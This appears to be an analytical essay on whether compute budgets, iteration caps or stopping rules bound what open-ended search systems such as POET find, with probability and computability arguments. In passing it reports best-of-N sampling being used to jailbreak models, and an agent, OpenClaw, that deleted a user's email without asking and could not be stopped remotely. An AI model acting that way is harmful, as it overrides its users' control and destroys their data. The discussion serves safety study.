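# Can a compute budget or a run limit bound open-ended search?

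## What open-ended search is and how a run can be limited

Open-ended search algorithms keep producing new things, with no fixed objective that would end the run once reached. These products, which researchers call artifacts, may be computer programs, robot controllers, virtual environments or AI agents. The field grew out of artificial life, where programmers tried to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in a computer. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up as a way to invent training tasks, neural-network designs and perhaps general AI.

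A developer who dislikes what an ordinary optimiser produces can rewrite its objective. Open-ended search has no objective to rewrite, but its developer still decides how long it runs and how much computing it gets. Few researchers have directly studied whether limiting these also limits what the search finds. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that had another purpose, or from searches with a target, whose results may not apply to open-ended search.

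### Directed and open-ended search

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call the ordinary case "directed search": a researcher writes a function that measures the desired outcome, and the algorithm adjusts a set of parameters to score well on it. Such a search has a natural end. Under the benchmark rules in *GPU Based Differential Evolution* (2024), a run ends when its error reaches 10⁻⁸. If it doesn't reach that error, it ends after 5 million evaluations on problems with 50 variables, or 10 million on problems with 100. Other directed searches end when the score stops improving. The algorithm in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) stops after 30 generations without a better solution, because trials showed that 25 to 30 gave a good trade-off between running time and solution quality.

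In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) treat life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. People who build open-ended algorithms usually hope for growing diversity and complexity rather than a solution to a particular problem. Stanley and Lehman introduced one such method, novelty search, which drops the performance score and gives more offspring to candidates that behave differently from everything the search has produced so far.

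The case for rewarding novelty rather than progress toward a goal rests on stepping stones, which are artifacts that make a later one reachable whether or not they resemble it. A precursor of wings doesn't make a creature walk faster, so a search that rewards walking speed discards it, along with whatever it might have led to. In an experiment that Stanley and colleagues recount, novelty search began with simulated two-legged robots that could not walk and produced ones that could. On average, these robots walked significantly better than those produced by a search that rewarded walking.

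The people running an open-ended search still want something from it. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the "ideal objective" in the experimenter's mind from the "explicit incentives" in the code. For example, an experimenter may hope for general intelligence but program only a pressure to survive and reproduce. A person watching the run may therefore recognise a success or a danger that the program does not test for.

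### The loop

Many open-ended systems repeat some version of these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, the store of earlier artifacts from which the search builds new ones.
2. Vary the parent. Whatever proposes the variant is the searcher: random mutation, an evolution strategy (a method that shifts parameters towards better-scoring random variations) or a language model.
3. Test the variant.
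4. Add it to the archive if it is new and passes a minimal criterion, which is a pass mark rather than a score to maximise. In a search that invents mazes, the pass mark might be that some existing agent can solve the maze.

The pseudocode of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, shows a current form of the loop. Its inputs are a starting agent, a benchmark suite and a maximum number of iterations, T. In each iteration, the program selects parents from the archive, has each one produce a modified copy of itself, and scores the copies on the benchmark. A copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This is a mixed case because the loop measures copies against a fixed benchmark, but no score ends the run, which stops only after T iterations.

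### When does the output count as open-ended?

A program that prints random numbers also runs without an objective, but it isn't inventive. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) excludes such a program by defining a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

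The observer has seen the artifacts up to time t and uses a statistical model of them to predict a later artifact, the one at time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

With the observer's knowledge frozen at t, there is always a harder artifact to predict further on. The system is learnable if

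for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A longer history makes the same artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose she has read the first ten. Novelty means that every later paper is eventually followed by one that would surprise her even more. Learnability means that paper 20 would surprise her less if she had read fifteen papers instead of ten.

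Novelty and learnability are both necessary. A television that shows uniform noise is learnable for a while, but once the observer's model matches the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the noise is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it keeps surprising the viewer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so it is not learnable. The observer must also fix the measure of error beforehand, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's artifacts and find novelty in its own inventions.

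*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) also uses this definition. The definition places no condition on objectives, so AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, counts as open-ended for human experts even though every game has a winner. Having no fixed objective is therefore a separate condition, and it is what leaves a run without a natural end. The definition also covers all future times, so no finite run can confirm that a system meets it. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by describing a weaker kind of system that is "finitely" open-ended, up to some time horizon.

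### Five kinds of budget

A budget is a limit the developer sets before the run. The developer can measure it in evaluations (tests of candidate artifacts), generations (rounds of the loop), computing operations, wall-clock time or money. In a toy case, these units are easy to convert into one another.

Suppose a search tests 100 candidates per generation for 1,000 generations, and each test occupies one processor core for one minute. The run's 100,000 tests take about 1,667 core-hours. On 100 cores, the run takes 16.7 hours, and at an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, it costs about $83. As long as each test takes a minute, the run stops at the same point whichever of these numbers the developer sets as the limit. Now suppose each test takes four minutes, perhaps because the agents being tested have become larger.

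| Budget | Limit | Generations completed | Core-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 100,000 tests | 1,000 | 6,667 |
| Generations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,667 |
| Computing | 1,667 core-hours | 250 | 1,667 |
| Wall-clock time | 16.7 hours | 250 on 100 cores; 1,000 on 400 cores | 1,667; 6,667 |
| Money | $83 | 250 at 5 cents per core-hour; 500 at 2.5 cents | 1,667; 3,333 |

The generation cap now allows four times as much computing, while the computing cap stops the run at generation 250. Extra cores can offset the wall-clock cap if one test can run on four cores at once. Falling prices loosen the money cap without anyone deciding to do so.

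Evaluations and generations are equivalent measures in the table only because the population stays at 100. Larger or parallel populations often reduce the number of generations a search needs but require more computing in each one, as *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) explains. With 400 candidates per generation, a cap of 1,000 generations permits 400,000 evaluations, and a cap of 100,000 evaluations ends the run at generation 250.

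Some claims in the literature on directed search hold only when the computation per step stays steady. *Numerical Optimization Methods in the environment with Quantum Noise* (2025), which surveys common ways to end a run, describes a cap on evaluations as a direct control on total computation, because evaluation is often the operation that takes the most. In the toy case this is true until the tests grow longer, when total computation quadruples under the same cap. *The MOEADr Package* (2018), which documents software for searches with several objectives at once, gives a more careful account of the units. It describes iteration counts as suited to comparisons in which the computation per iteration hardly differs, and wall-clock time as sensitive to whatever else the machine is doing. The software checks an evaluation cap only once per iteration, so a run can slightly exceed it. In the toy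 case, a cap of 99,901 tests would allow all 100,000.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) models searches in which the cost of each step may depend on everything the search has done before. The theory concerns searches that return one final answer, but costs are, if anything, more likely to change in open-ended search, where developers hope that the artifacts will become more complex.

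Compute budgets are usually meant to prevent waste. Sheth and colleagues discuss computing in terms of wasted resources, using the example of FunSearch, a system that evolves programs for mathematical problems and took about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. They ask for adaptive resource limits because nobody can predict when, or whether, a search will produce something useful. This is a reason to limit a run, but it doesn't show that the limit prevents the search from producing any particular artifact.

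### Stopping rules and human decisions

A stopping rule ends a run based on what has been observed in it so far. *The MOEADr Package* makes the same distinction between termination criteria that end a run when a budget of time, evaluations or iterations runs out and those that end it when a measured quantity, such as lack of improvement or loss of diversity, crosses a threshold.

In Tuisov's model, K is the total computation used when the search stops, and L is the loss from acting on the answer it returns. Under a fixed budget B, the search must keep K ≤ B. When computation is given a weight λ, the search chooses when to stop to minimise the expected value of L + λK, and continues only while some further step is expected to reduce L by more than it increases λK. Exact search stops only when the search history proves that the answer is optimal. The limit K ≤ B can apply to any search. The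 second condition needs L and the third needs a proof of optimality, but an open-ended search supplies neither because it returns an archive rather than a final answer. Tuisov doesn't discuss open-ended search, so this is an inference from his model.

A stopping rule can end a search much sooner than a fixed budget would. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 searched for strategies against a fixed standard. One stopping rule ended runs after 8 or 9 trials, while the fixed budget allowed 103. The short runs cost roughly $0.10 rather than $1.80, and the strategies they selected did about as well on fresh data, with overlapping margins of error. Another rule in the same experiment granted further trials for certified successes. Each of its three runs was rewarded for a candidate that a final re-check later rejected, and all three used the full 103 trials. A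 stopping rule depends on the accuracy of the observations it uses, and without a budget these runs might have gone on longer.

Working systems mix the two. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), AI agents search for solutions to problems in computer systems, mathematics and programming contests. A shared budget ends the run, with an iteration limit only as a backstop. Within the run, a session ends when the agent judges that it has stalled or that carrying its accumulated context costs more than starting fresh. Each session is also limited to 20 or 25 candidates and 8 or 10 hours, depending on the task. The launching program may raise the time limit when it is too short for the permitted number of candidates, so the configured time limit is not firm.

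A person can also halt a run for reasons nobody specified beforehand. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people might stop a problematic agent, but warn that constant human attention could make a search too expensive to scale. Sheth and colleagues describe a milder intervention, in which people filter the artifacts that pass to later rounds while the search continues. Either way, the person needs a working control. Sheth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenClaw, an agent given an ordinary task rather than an open-ended one, lost an instruction to ask first and began deleting its user's email. The user could not stop it remotely.

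A search can also resume after a run is halted. To measure how much chance matters, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a fixed interval, then splitting it into several continuations with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. This works only because a saved run can be restarted.

### Four views of what a limit does

One view is that a budget limits what a search can find, because some artifacts can be reached only through a long series of stepping stones that a short run never completes. Another is that the search space sets the limit. POET, for example, invents obstacle courses together with agents to cross them, and once such a system has produced every course it can express, more computing adds nothing. Others would say that a budget only delays discovery, since somebody can resume the run, repeat it on cheaper hardware or give it a better searcher.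 The last view is that developers should stop a run because of what it produces, regardless of its length.

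## The view that a budget limits what can be found

A run that tests a million candidates can find at most a million artifacts, whatever the search rewards. A developer can enforce this limit with only a counter, without writing an objective or understanding any of the artifacts. By contrast, a stopping rule depends on some measurement of the run, and a person who halts a run has to recognise what is wrong with it.

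A budget ends the run, but people who rely on it for safety also need dangerous artifacts to be so rare that a short run will almost certainly miss them. Sheth and colleagues ask for resource limits on open-ended search, but their concern is waste. Support for the claim about rarity has to come from the mathematics of sampling, theoretical biology and the theory of computation. The results from these fields were not developed for caps on open-ended search, and several assume a fixed target, so applying them here is an inference.

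### A finite number of draws

Take the simplest possible searcher, which makes every proposal independently and has the same probability p of hitting a given result each time. One proposal misses with probability 1 − p, and N proposals all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

The right-hand side adds up the N chances. It counts a run with several hits more than once, so it can only overstate the chance of at least one hit. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the budget is one million proposals, the chance of a hit is at most 1 in 10,000. Doubling the budget at most doubles that chance. A 50% chance would take about 6.9 billion proposals.

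The "result" can be a class of artifacts. If a developer worries about any program that could do a certain kind of damage, p is the combined probability of all such programs, which may be far larger than the probability of any single program.

The bound also holds when proposals are not independent. Suppose each proposal depends on everything the search has done so far, and let pᵢ be the chance that proposal i hits, given that history. If no pᵢ exceeds p, the chance of a hit in N proposals is still at most Np. In its most defensible form, then, the view is that a budget makes a result unlikely to be found if the result stays improbable at every point in the run. An archive can break that condition, because earlier artifacts can make later ones much more probable.

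### What picking the best one adds

A search usually generates more than it keeps, so selection might seem to get around the sampling bound. The best-studied case is best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N outputs from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this moves the output away from what the model ordinarily produces. For each possible output, they divide its probability of being the winner by its probability of being drawn in a single sample, and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each output by its probability of being the winner. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

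The usual formula follows from ranks. Let u be the fraction of ordinary outputs that a given output beats. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, the probability density at u is N·u^(N−1), since all N draws must fall at or below the winner. The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over winners comes to

log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 6.6 nats for N = 2,000. Once N is large, doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats.

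Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The most the program can do is pick the better output every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws it makes. The formula is nearly exact when every output is rare. If no output has a probability above 10⁻¹⁰, their bound on the error at N = 1,000 is 0.0002 nats.

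Beirami and colleagues also show that the probability of a particular output being selected is exactly Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the share of ordinary outputs that score no higher than this one and G is the share that score strictly lower. Since F − G is the output's probability of appearing in a single draw, its probability of being selected is at most N times that. Better ranking can't raise the probability above Np, because it can only select from outputs that have been drawn.

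*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the divergence bound to more realistic scores and converts the divergence, measured in nats, into a limit on the gain in score. If the model's ordinary scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average score by at most σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This limit is about 3.4σ for N = 1,000 and about 5.1σ for a million draws, so a budget a thousand times larger raises it by less than two standard deviations. The same inequality applies to a property that nobody scored, such as how dangerous an output is, if its tails are equally light.

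These slow returns are the best quantitative support for the budget view, but they depend on what the model produces before selection. Mroueh shows that heavier tails can lift the ceiling but a better selection method can't. Nobody knows how heavy the tails are for artifacts that no search has yet produced. A modest divergence can also be enough to do harm. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-N sampling as an effective way to jailbreak language models, or get answers that safety training was meant to prevent. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 500 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have about an 86% chance of producing at least one.

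Best-of-N sampling also draws from the same unchanged model every time, whereas each round of an open-ended search builds on earlier ones. Suppose a search spends 1,000 evaluations on 100 rounds and keeps the best of ten candidates in each. Each round can shift the outcome by up to 1.4 nats, and the shifts add up, so the ceiling for the whole run is about 140 nats rather than 5.9. The search may fall far short of that ceiling, but the budget no longer rules out reaching it. Beirami and colleagues describe a related effect in text generation, where picking the best continuation block by block generally reaches a similar balance of score and divergence with about a tenth as many samples as comparing finished answers.

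### How an archive weakens the bound

Suppose a result lies five steps from the starting point, and a trial that starts from the latest completed step has a 1% chance of completing the next one. The chance of completing all five steps in a single trial is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, so reaching the result that way takes ten billion trials on average. If the search stores every completed step and works from the latest one, each step takes 100 trials on average and all five take 500.

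| Trials allowed | Chance of reaching the result in one jump | Chance if the search keeps every step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 in a billion | 0.015% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.3% |
| 500 | 5 in 100 million | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 97% |

In the right-hand column, a cap of 50 trials would still almost always prevent the discovery, but a cap based on the one-jump probability would be about 20,000 times too high. A developer who knew only that the result had a one-jump probability of 10⁻¹⁰ might allow a million trials and expect a risk of 1 in 10,000. With a working archive, a million trials would almost certainly produce the result, and keeping the risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a cap of about 46 trials.

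The example favours the archive because it assumes that the search keeps each intermediate artifact and always chooses the right parent. If the search divided its trials equally between the right parent and 999 other artifacts, it would need about 500,000 trials on average. That is a thousand times as many as in the example, but still 20,000 times fewer than the single jump would need. The POET experiments offer evidence on whether real searches advance through such steps.

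Biologists face a similar problem, because the number of possible genetic sequences far exceeds the number that living things have ever tried. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long a population takes to find a sequence with a new function. In their basic model, the target region contains all sequences that differ from a central one at no more than a certain fraction of positions. Every sequence outside that region is equally fit, and mutations arise one at a time.

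DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the one at the centre of the target region at about three-quarters of its positions. Once a population gets closer than that, a random mutation is more likely to move it away from the centre than towards it. If the target region is narrower than this distance, the expected discovery time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that parallel searches starting far from the centre have almost no chance of success if the number of searches and the time allowed both grow only polynomially with sequence length.

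This result supports the budget view as strongly as any, since no practical compute budget would be enough for sufficiently long sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues also found a way for evolution to avoid this limit, which they call a regeneration process. Gene duplication, or something like it, keeps supplying new starting sequences that are only a few mutations from the target. Most searches drift away and fail, but there are enough attempts for one to succeed quickly with high probability. The proof holds even without any help from natural selection. The process needs both the nearby starting points and the repeated attempts. A single search that starts close to the target still has an exponential expected time, because it will probably drift away and won't be restarted.

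A small calculation shows why repetition helps so much. A sequence of 1,000 letters that is wrong at exactly two positions has 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, since each letter can change into three others. To fix the sequence in two mutations, the first must correct one of the errors and the second must correct the other. The probability of this is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or 1 in 4.5 million. A few million attempts of two mutations each will probably succeed, although the space contains about 10⁶⁰² sequences.

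An archive lets a search return to a promising artifact any number of times, so it can serve the same function as gene duplication in this model. This comparison is an inference. The model has a target, but in the basic version the target doesn't guide the population and only determines when timing stops. A search can come across an artifact in the same way without looking for it.

*The Arrival of the Frequent*, a study of how populations discover new phenotypes (the traits that genetic sequences produce), found that discovery times vary over many orders of magnitude, with common phenotypes appearing much sooner than rare ones. In large, varied populations, the most common phenotypes typically appear within one or two generations, because some individuals are likely to carry them already. Rarer phenotypes take longer because the population must first explore mutations that leave the current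 trait unchanged. A generation cap may therefore effectively exclude one phenotype without excluding another.

How much a budget limits discovery thus depends on the probabilities of the steps, which nobody knows before the run. Statistical estimates of what remains unseen need data from a run already under way. The probabilities also depend on the searcher as much as on the result. If a language model completed each of the five steps in one trial out of ten instead of one in a hundred, the average number of trials needed would fall from 500 to 50.

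### Valiant's bound on generations

The budget view lacks a theory that predicts how many generations an artifact needs. Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) comes closest to providing one. Valiant wanted to know which biological mechanisms can evolve in realistic populations within realistic periods, and which are too complex.

The theory treats a mechanism as a function of n inputs, each on or off. An ideal function gives the best response to every combination of inputs, and an organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones, from −1 to +1. In each generation, the population tries a limited number of variants. It moves to one that performs measurably better or, if there is none, to one that performs about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process reaches a performance above 1 − ε, with probability above 1 − ε, from any starting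 point. The number of generations must grow no faster than some polynomial in n and 1/ε, and the population size has similar limits.

This "generation polynomial" gives an upper bound on the number of generations needed to reach the target. A developer who wants a safety cap that keeps an artifact out of reach needs a lower bound, which would show how many generations are too few.

A parity function's output depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs in a hidden subset are on. Valiant shows that evolving an arbitrary parity function requires either a number of generations or a population that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is because even a guess that includes all but one of the relevant inputs agrees with the ideal function exactly half the time, as a coin toss would. With 100 inputs, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible subsets and no partial success to guide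 the population from one to the next.

By contrast, some functions respond only when every input in the hidden subset is on. Valiant proves that these functions are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally common, by adding, removing or swapping one input at a time. There are only about n² such changes to try in each generation. Sometimes a helpful change adds an input that the population later discards. Suppose the ideal function needs inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the organism starts by responding to everything, which is wrong in seven cases out of eight. Making its response depend on the irrelevant input 4 reduces the error to one half.

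A short budget can therefore keep a parity function out of reach, but not necessarily the second kind. The difference is whether intermediate attempts survive. Open-ended search can keep an artifact that earns no score, so a developer can't conclude that no path exists just because there is no scored path. Valiant suggests that biological evolution as a whole proceeds in stages, where the environment and the results of earlier stages happen to make the next target evolvable. The theory covers a single stage with a given target. It doesn't limit the number of stages or identify the next target, so it yields no usable number for a search without a given target.

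### What a developer can know before the run ends

Even an uncapped run has a limit of sorts, because the computer has finite memory. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) start from this fact in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. A closed system that follows fixed, deterministic rules and has finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. The longest it can go without repeating is its Poincaré recurrence time.

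One test case is the elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that change according to their neighbours. A row of w cells has 2ʷ possible states, so a row of ten must repeat a state within 1,024 steps. A row of 100 may take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps to do so, which is 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The finite-state limit therefore has no practical effect on any computer large enough to run an interesting search, although it still applies.

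The recurrence limit also applies only to closed systems. Adams and colleagues show that a part of a larger system can pass its own recurrence time, the point by which it would have to start repeating in isolation, if something outside it keeps changing its rules. Their definition of open-ended evolution requires a system both to outlast that time and to follow a path that no isolated equivalent could. They tested three ways of changing the rules, and only changes that depended on the system's own state kept producing open-endedness as the systems grew larger. By the same reasoning, a search that reads web pages or takes suggestions from people is an open system, so the size of its own memory doesn't determine when it must start repeating.

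López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, simulated networks of 100 on-off nodes for a million steps each. They scored each network on how much time it spent in different repeating patterns and how long those patterns were. They acknowledge that a million steps may miss very long cycles in a space of 2¹⁰⁰ states. A run of that length can't always distinguish a network that will never settle from one that hasn't settled yet.

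The title of that paper suggests a closer connection to this question than its experiments support. López-Díaz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability, and they add mechanisms that they consider related to it, such as random switching between sets of rules. Switching scored highest in sparsely connected networks whose nodes all updated together. It scored close to zero when the connections were uneven and the nodes updated at random. The experiments compared mechanisms within a fixed period, so they can't establish undecidability and didn't measure what a larger budget would have found.

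The earlier proof, in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016), builds on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call a system adapted when a short program can work out a description of the environment from the system's current state. They construct a system that runs another program in the background and is unadapted until that program finishes, then adapted from that point on. A general method for calculating when such systems become adapted would also solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

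The result concerns becoming adapted and staying adapted, but the same construction works for artifacts. A search could produce ordinary mazes until its background program finishes, and then produce artifact X. Such a search produces X only if the program finishes, so no general method can determine whether an uncapped search will ever produce X. Individual cases can still be easy. For example, a program that prints every possible string in order will eventually print any given string.

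Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also argue that undecidability matters in this field. They define strong open-ended evolution as growth in complexity without significant drops. Under the three measures of complexity they use, no algorithm can list all the times at which such a system becomes adapted, or even infinitely many of them. This result has limited implications for real searches because the theory assumes infinitely many possible states, which no computer has. Their example of a strongly open-ended system also couldn't run on a computer, since running it would require a solution to the halting problem.

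A cap on steps removes the undecidability, because a computer can run the search for N steps and check whether it has produced X. But the unit of the cap matters. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, notes that limiting the computing steps in every language model query guarantees that each query ends in an answer or a failure, while limiting only the number of queries does not. Similarly, a cap on evaluations or generations doesn't ensure that a run will end if one evaluation can go on forever, so the developer also needs a time limit on each evaluation.

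Lu's paper gives the budget view little other support. It is mainly about when a self-improving agent can safely do without its teacher, and it states that its results set no limit on the rate of future self-improvement. It describes an agent that stores more and more answers in a table. The agent can keep getting faster on a growing range of inputs, even though the class of problems it could in principle solve never changes.

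An answer can be known to exist and still take many steps to find. Suppose a predictor could always tell, in far fewer than N steps, whether a program will produce X within N steps. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite, producing X if the forecast is no and withholding it if the forecast is yes. The forecast for that program would be wrong, so no predictor can be both that fast and always right. Some searches may still be predictable. Without a reliable forecast for a particular search, a developer who sets N knows that the run will end but may have to use the whole budget to learn whether the run produces X.

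## The view that the search space sets the limit, and the POET plateaus

A compute budget limits discovery only while more computing would still turn up something new. The researchers who built POET, a search that invents obstacle courses and walkers to cross them, expect more computing to stop turning up anything new at some point. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the search would keep diversifying for as long as the available computing and the space of possible environments allowed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) emphasized the space in *Enhanced POET*, writing that even with the right algorithm, "innovation will eventually grind to a halt if the domain ...".

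The environment encoding, which is the set of parameters or the network that describes each environment, limits which environments a search can produce. In the 2019 encoding, a gap can be at most 10 units wide and a stump at most 5 units high, so no run could produce an 11-unit gap, however long it lasted. A developer can read this limit off the settings before the run starts, whereas a limit based on the compute budget depends on probabilities that nobody knows in advance. However, the encoding limits only the courses. It doesn't determine what the walkers will learn to do on them, or how many of the possible courses a particular run will reach.

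### How POET works

Each course in POET is a strip of ground seen from the side, with its own simulated two-legged walker. A small neural network controls the walker, turning 24 sensor readings into four motor commands through two hidden layers of 40 units each. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and motor effort, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

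A run begins with one flat course and one walker whose network has random weights. The program then repeats these steps, some of them only at set intervals:

1. **Mutate courses.** The program picks courses whose walkers already score at least 200 and changes some of their parameters at random, for example by raising the maximum stump height by 0.2. It makes 512 such variants at a time.
2. **Apply the minimal criterion.** A new course stays in the running only if the walker assigned to it scores between 50 and 300. A lower score means that the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher one that it is too easy. Courses that differ most from earlier ones get priority.
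3. **Train the walkers.** Each walker improves on its own course through evolution strategies.
4. **Transfer walkers.** The program tries copies of walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training. A copy that beats the resident walker replaces it.
5. **Retire old courses.** When the number of active courses exceeds a preset maximum, the oldest one drops out.

Wang and colleagues call the store of retired courses an archive, but it works differently from the archives in earlier sections. POET compares new courses with the retired ones to avoid reinventing them, and takes parents only from the active courses. The maximum number of active courses depends on the available compute, so a tight budget also limits how many branches a run can pursue at once.

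In the training step, the program tests many slightly altered copies of a walker. If w stands for the walker's weights, the update is

w ← w + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Eᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ is a random direction, σ is the size of the alteration, and Eᵢ is the score of a walker with weights w + σεᵢ. The number of copies, n, is 512, and α sets the step size. Each step moves the weights towards the directions that score well. In practice, the program replaces the raw scores with ranks so that a few extreme scores don't dominate.

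Every walker therefore has a fixed objective, but the run as a whole has none. The loop in the 2019 pseudocode runs for a number of iterations given as an input. Even a limited number of iterations can require a lot of computing, since one iteration of training with 20 active courses takes 20 × 512, or 10,240, trial walks.

### The 2019 runs

Wang and colleagues carried out three main runs of up to 25,200 iterations with 20 active courses. Each run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. The courses could combine stumps, gaps and rough ground, and the team graded each course by how many of three conditions it met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the corresponding values in the standard benchmark that the team took its walker from.

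| Difficulty of course | Conditions met | Average iterations to solve, counted from the course's creation |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 1 | 638 ± 133 |
| Very challenging | 2 | 1,180 ± 343 |
| Extremely challenging | 3 | 2,178 ± 368 |

At this scale, a budget matters. A run that stopped 1,000 iterations after an extremely challenging course appeared would usually stop before any walker had solved it. The averages also leave out the time needed to generate the course's ancestors.

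The team then trained new walkers directly on three hard courses that POET had solved, using evolution strategies alone. One course had gaps, one had rough ground and one had stumps. The team made five attempts on each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, against the 230 needed for success. Many of these walkers moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

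A hand-built curriculum did better. It started on flat ground and gradually increased the difficulty towards that of the target course, with as many training steps as POET had used on the sequence of courses leading to that target. It often solved courses at the lowest difficulty level but fell well short at the upper two.

These comparisons suggest that the same amount of computing can produce very different results depending on how the search uses it. But they favour POET in two ways. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, so the comparisons could not reveal courses that POET would miss and a curriculum would solve. The budget also covered only the line of courses leading to the target, while a full POET run uses computing on all the other branches as well.

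One walker's history shows how the branches help one another. On flat ground, it had learned to shuffle in a crouch. At iteration 400, a mutation produced a similar course with small stumps, and a copy of the crouching walker moved there. It stumbled for several hundred iterations until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. After 3,000 iterations it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching gait given the same training. The crouching walker hardly changed when the team switched off transfer and trained it for another 3,000 iterations.

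Such replacements were common. Each run made nearly 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker, and about half succeeded. In three further runs without transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging course. This is direct evidence for the stepping stones, and the budget view has to account for it.

This comparison also complicates the view that the search space sets the limit. Both versions had the same courses available, but one never reached the hardest class. The search method determines how much of the space defined by the encoding a run actually reaches.

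### Enhanced POET and the measure called ANNECS

The 2019 paper identified two limits that a longer run could not overcome. Obstacle sizes had maximum values, so the search could "max out" the difficulty, and the walker's body never changed, which limited how wide a gap it could jump. Enhanced POET addressed the first limit by replacing the list of obstacles with a second kind of neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. These networks start very small and produce flat or sloping ground. As mutations add nodes and connections, the landscapes become more intricate. In theory, such networks can describe any landscape at any level of detail.

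The new encoding had no stump heights or gap widths to compare, so it required a new measure of novelty. Wang and colleagues treated two courses as different if they ranked the walkers differently. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. The program scores all active and archived walkers on each course, converts the scores to ranks and measures the distance between the lists of ranks. Enhanced POET also made it harder for a newcomer to replace a resident walker. The newcomer has to beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores, both before and after a step of training.

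To find out whether a run was still inventing, the team introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets both of these conditions:

- It passes the minimal criterion, neither too hard nor too easy, when measured against all the walkers that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
- The run eventually solves it.

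A mutated course that seems hard for the current walkers doesn't count if a walker archived long ago can already cross it easily. A course with a gap that no walker ever jumps doesn't count either. The count can't fall, so it levels off when a run stops producing novel courses. Because a course counts only once it is solved, and a hard one may take thousands of iterations to solve, the count can understate what a run produced shortly before it ended.

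The Enhanced POET experiments used 60,000 iterations and 40 active courses, and each run took about 12 days on 750 cores. The team compared five runs of Enhanced POET with runs of the original POET. The two had similar ANNECS scores at first, but the original's median curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The curve for Enhanced POET kept rising almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after about 30,000.

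The last two-thirds of the original system's run added little, so a cap of 20,000 iterations would have prevented almost no new courses from being solved. The same cap would have stopped Enhanced POET in the middle of its productive period. The 2019 runs ended at 25,200 iterations, so they could hardly have revealed such a plateau even with identical settings.

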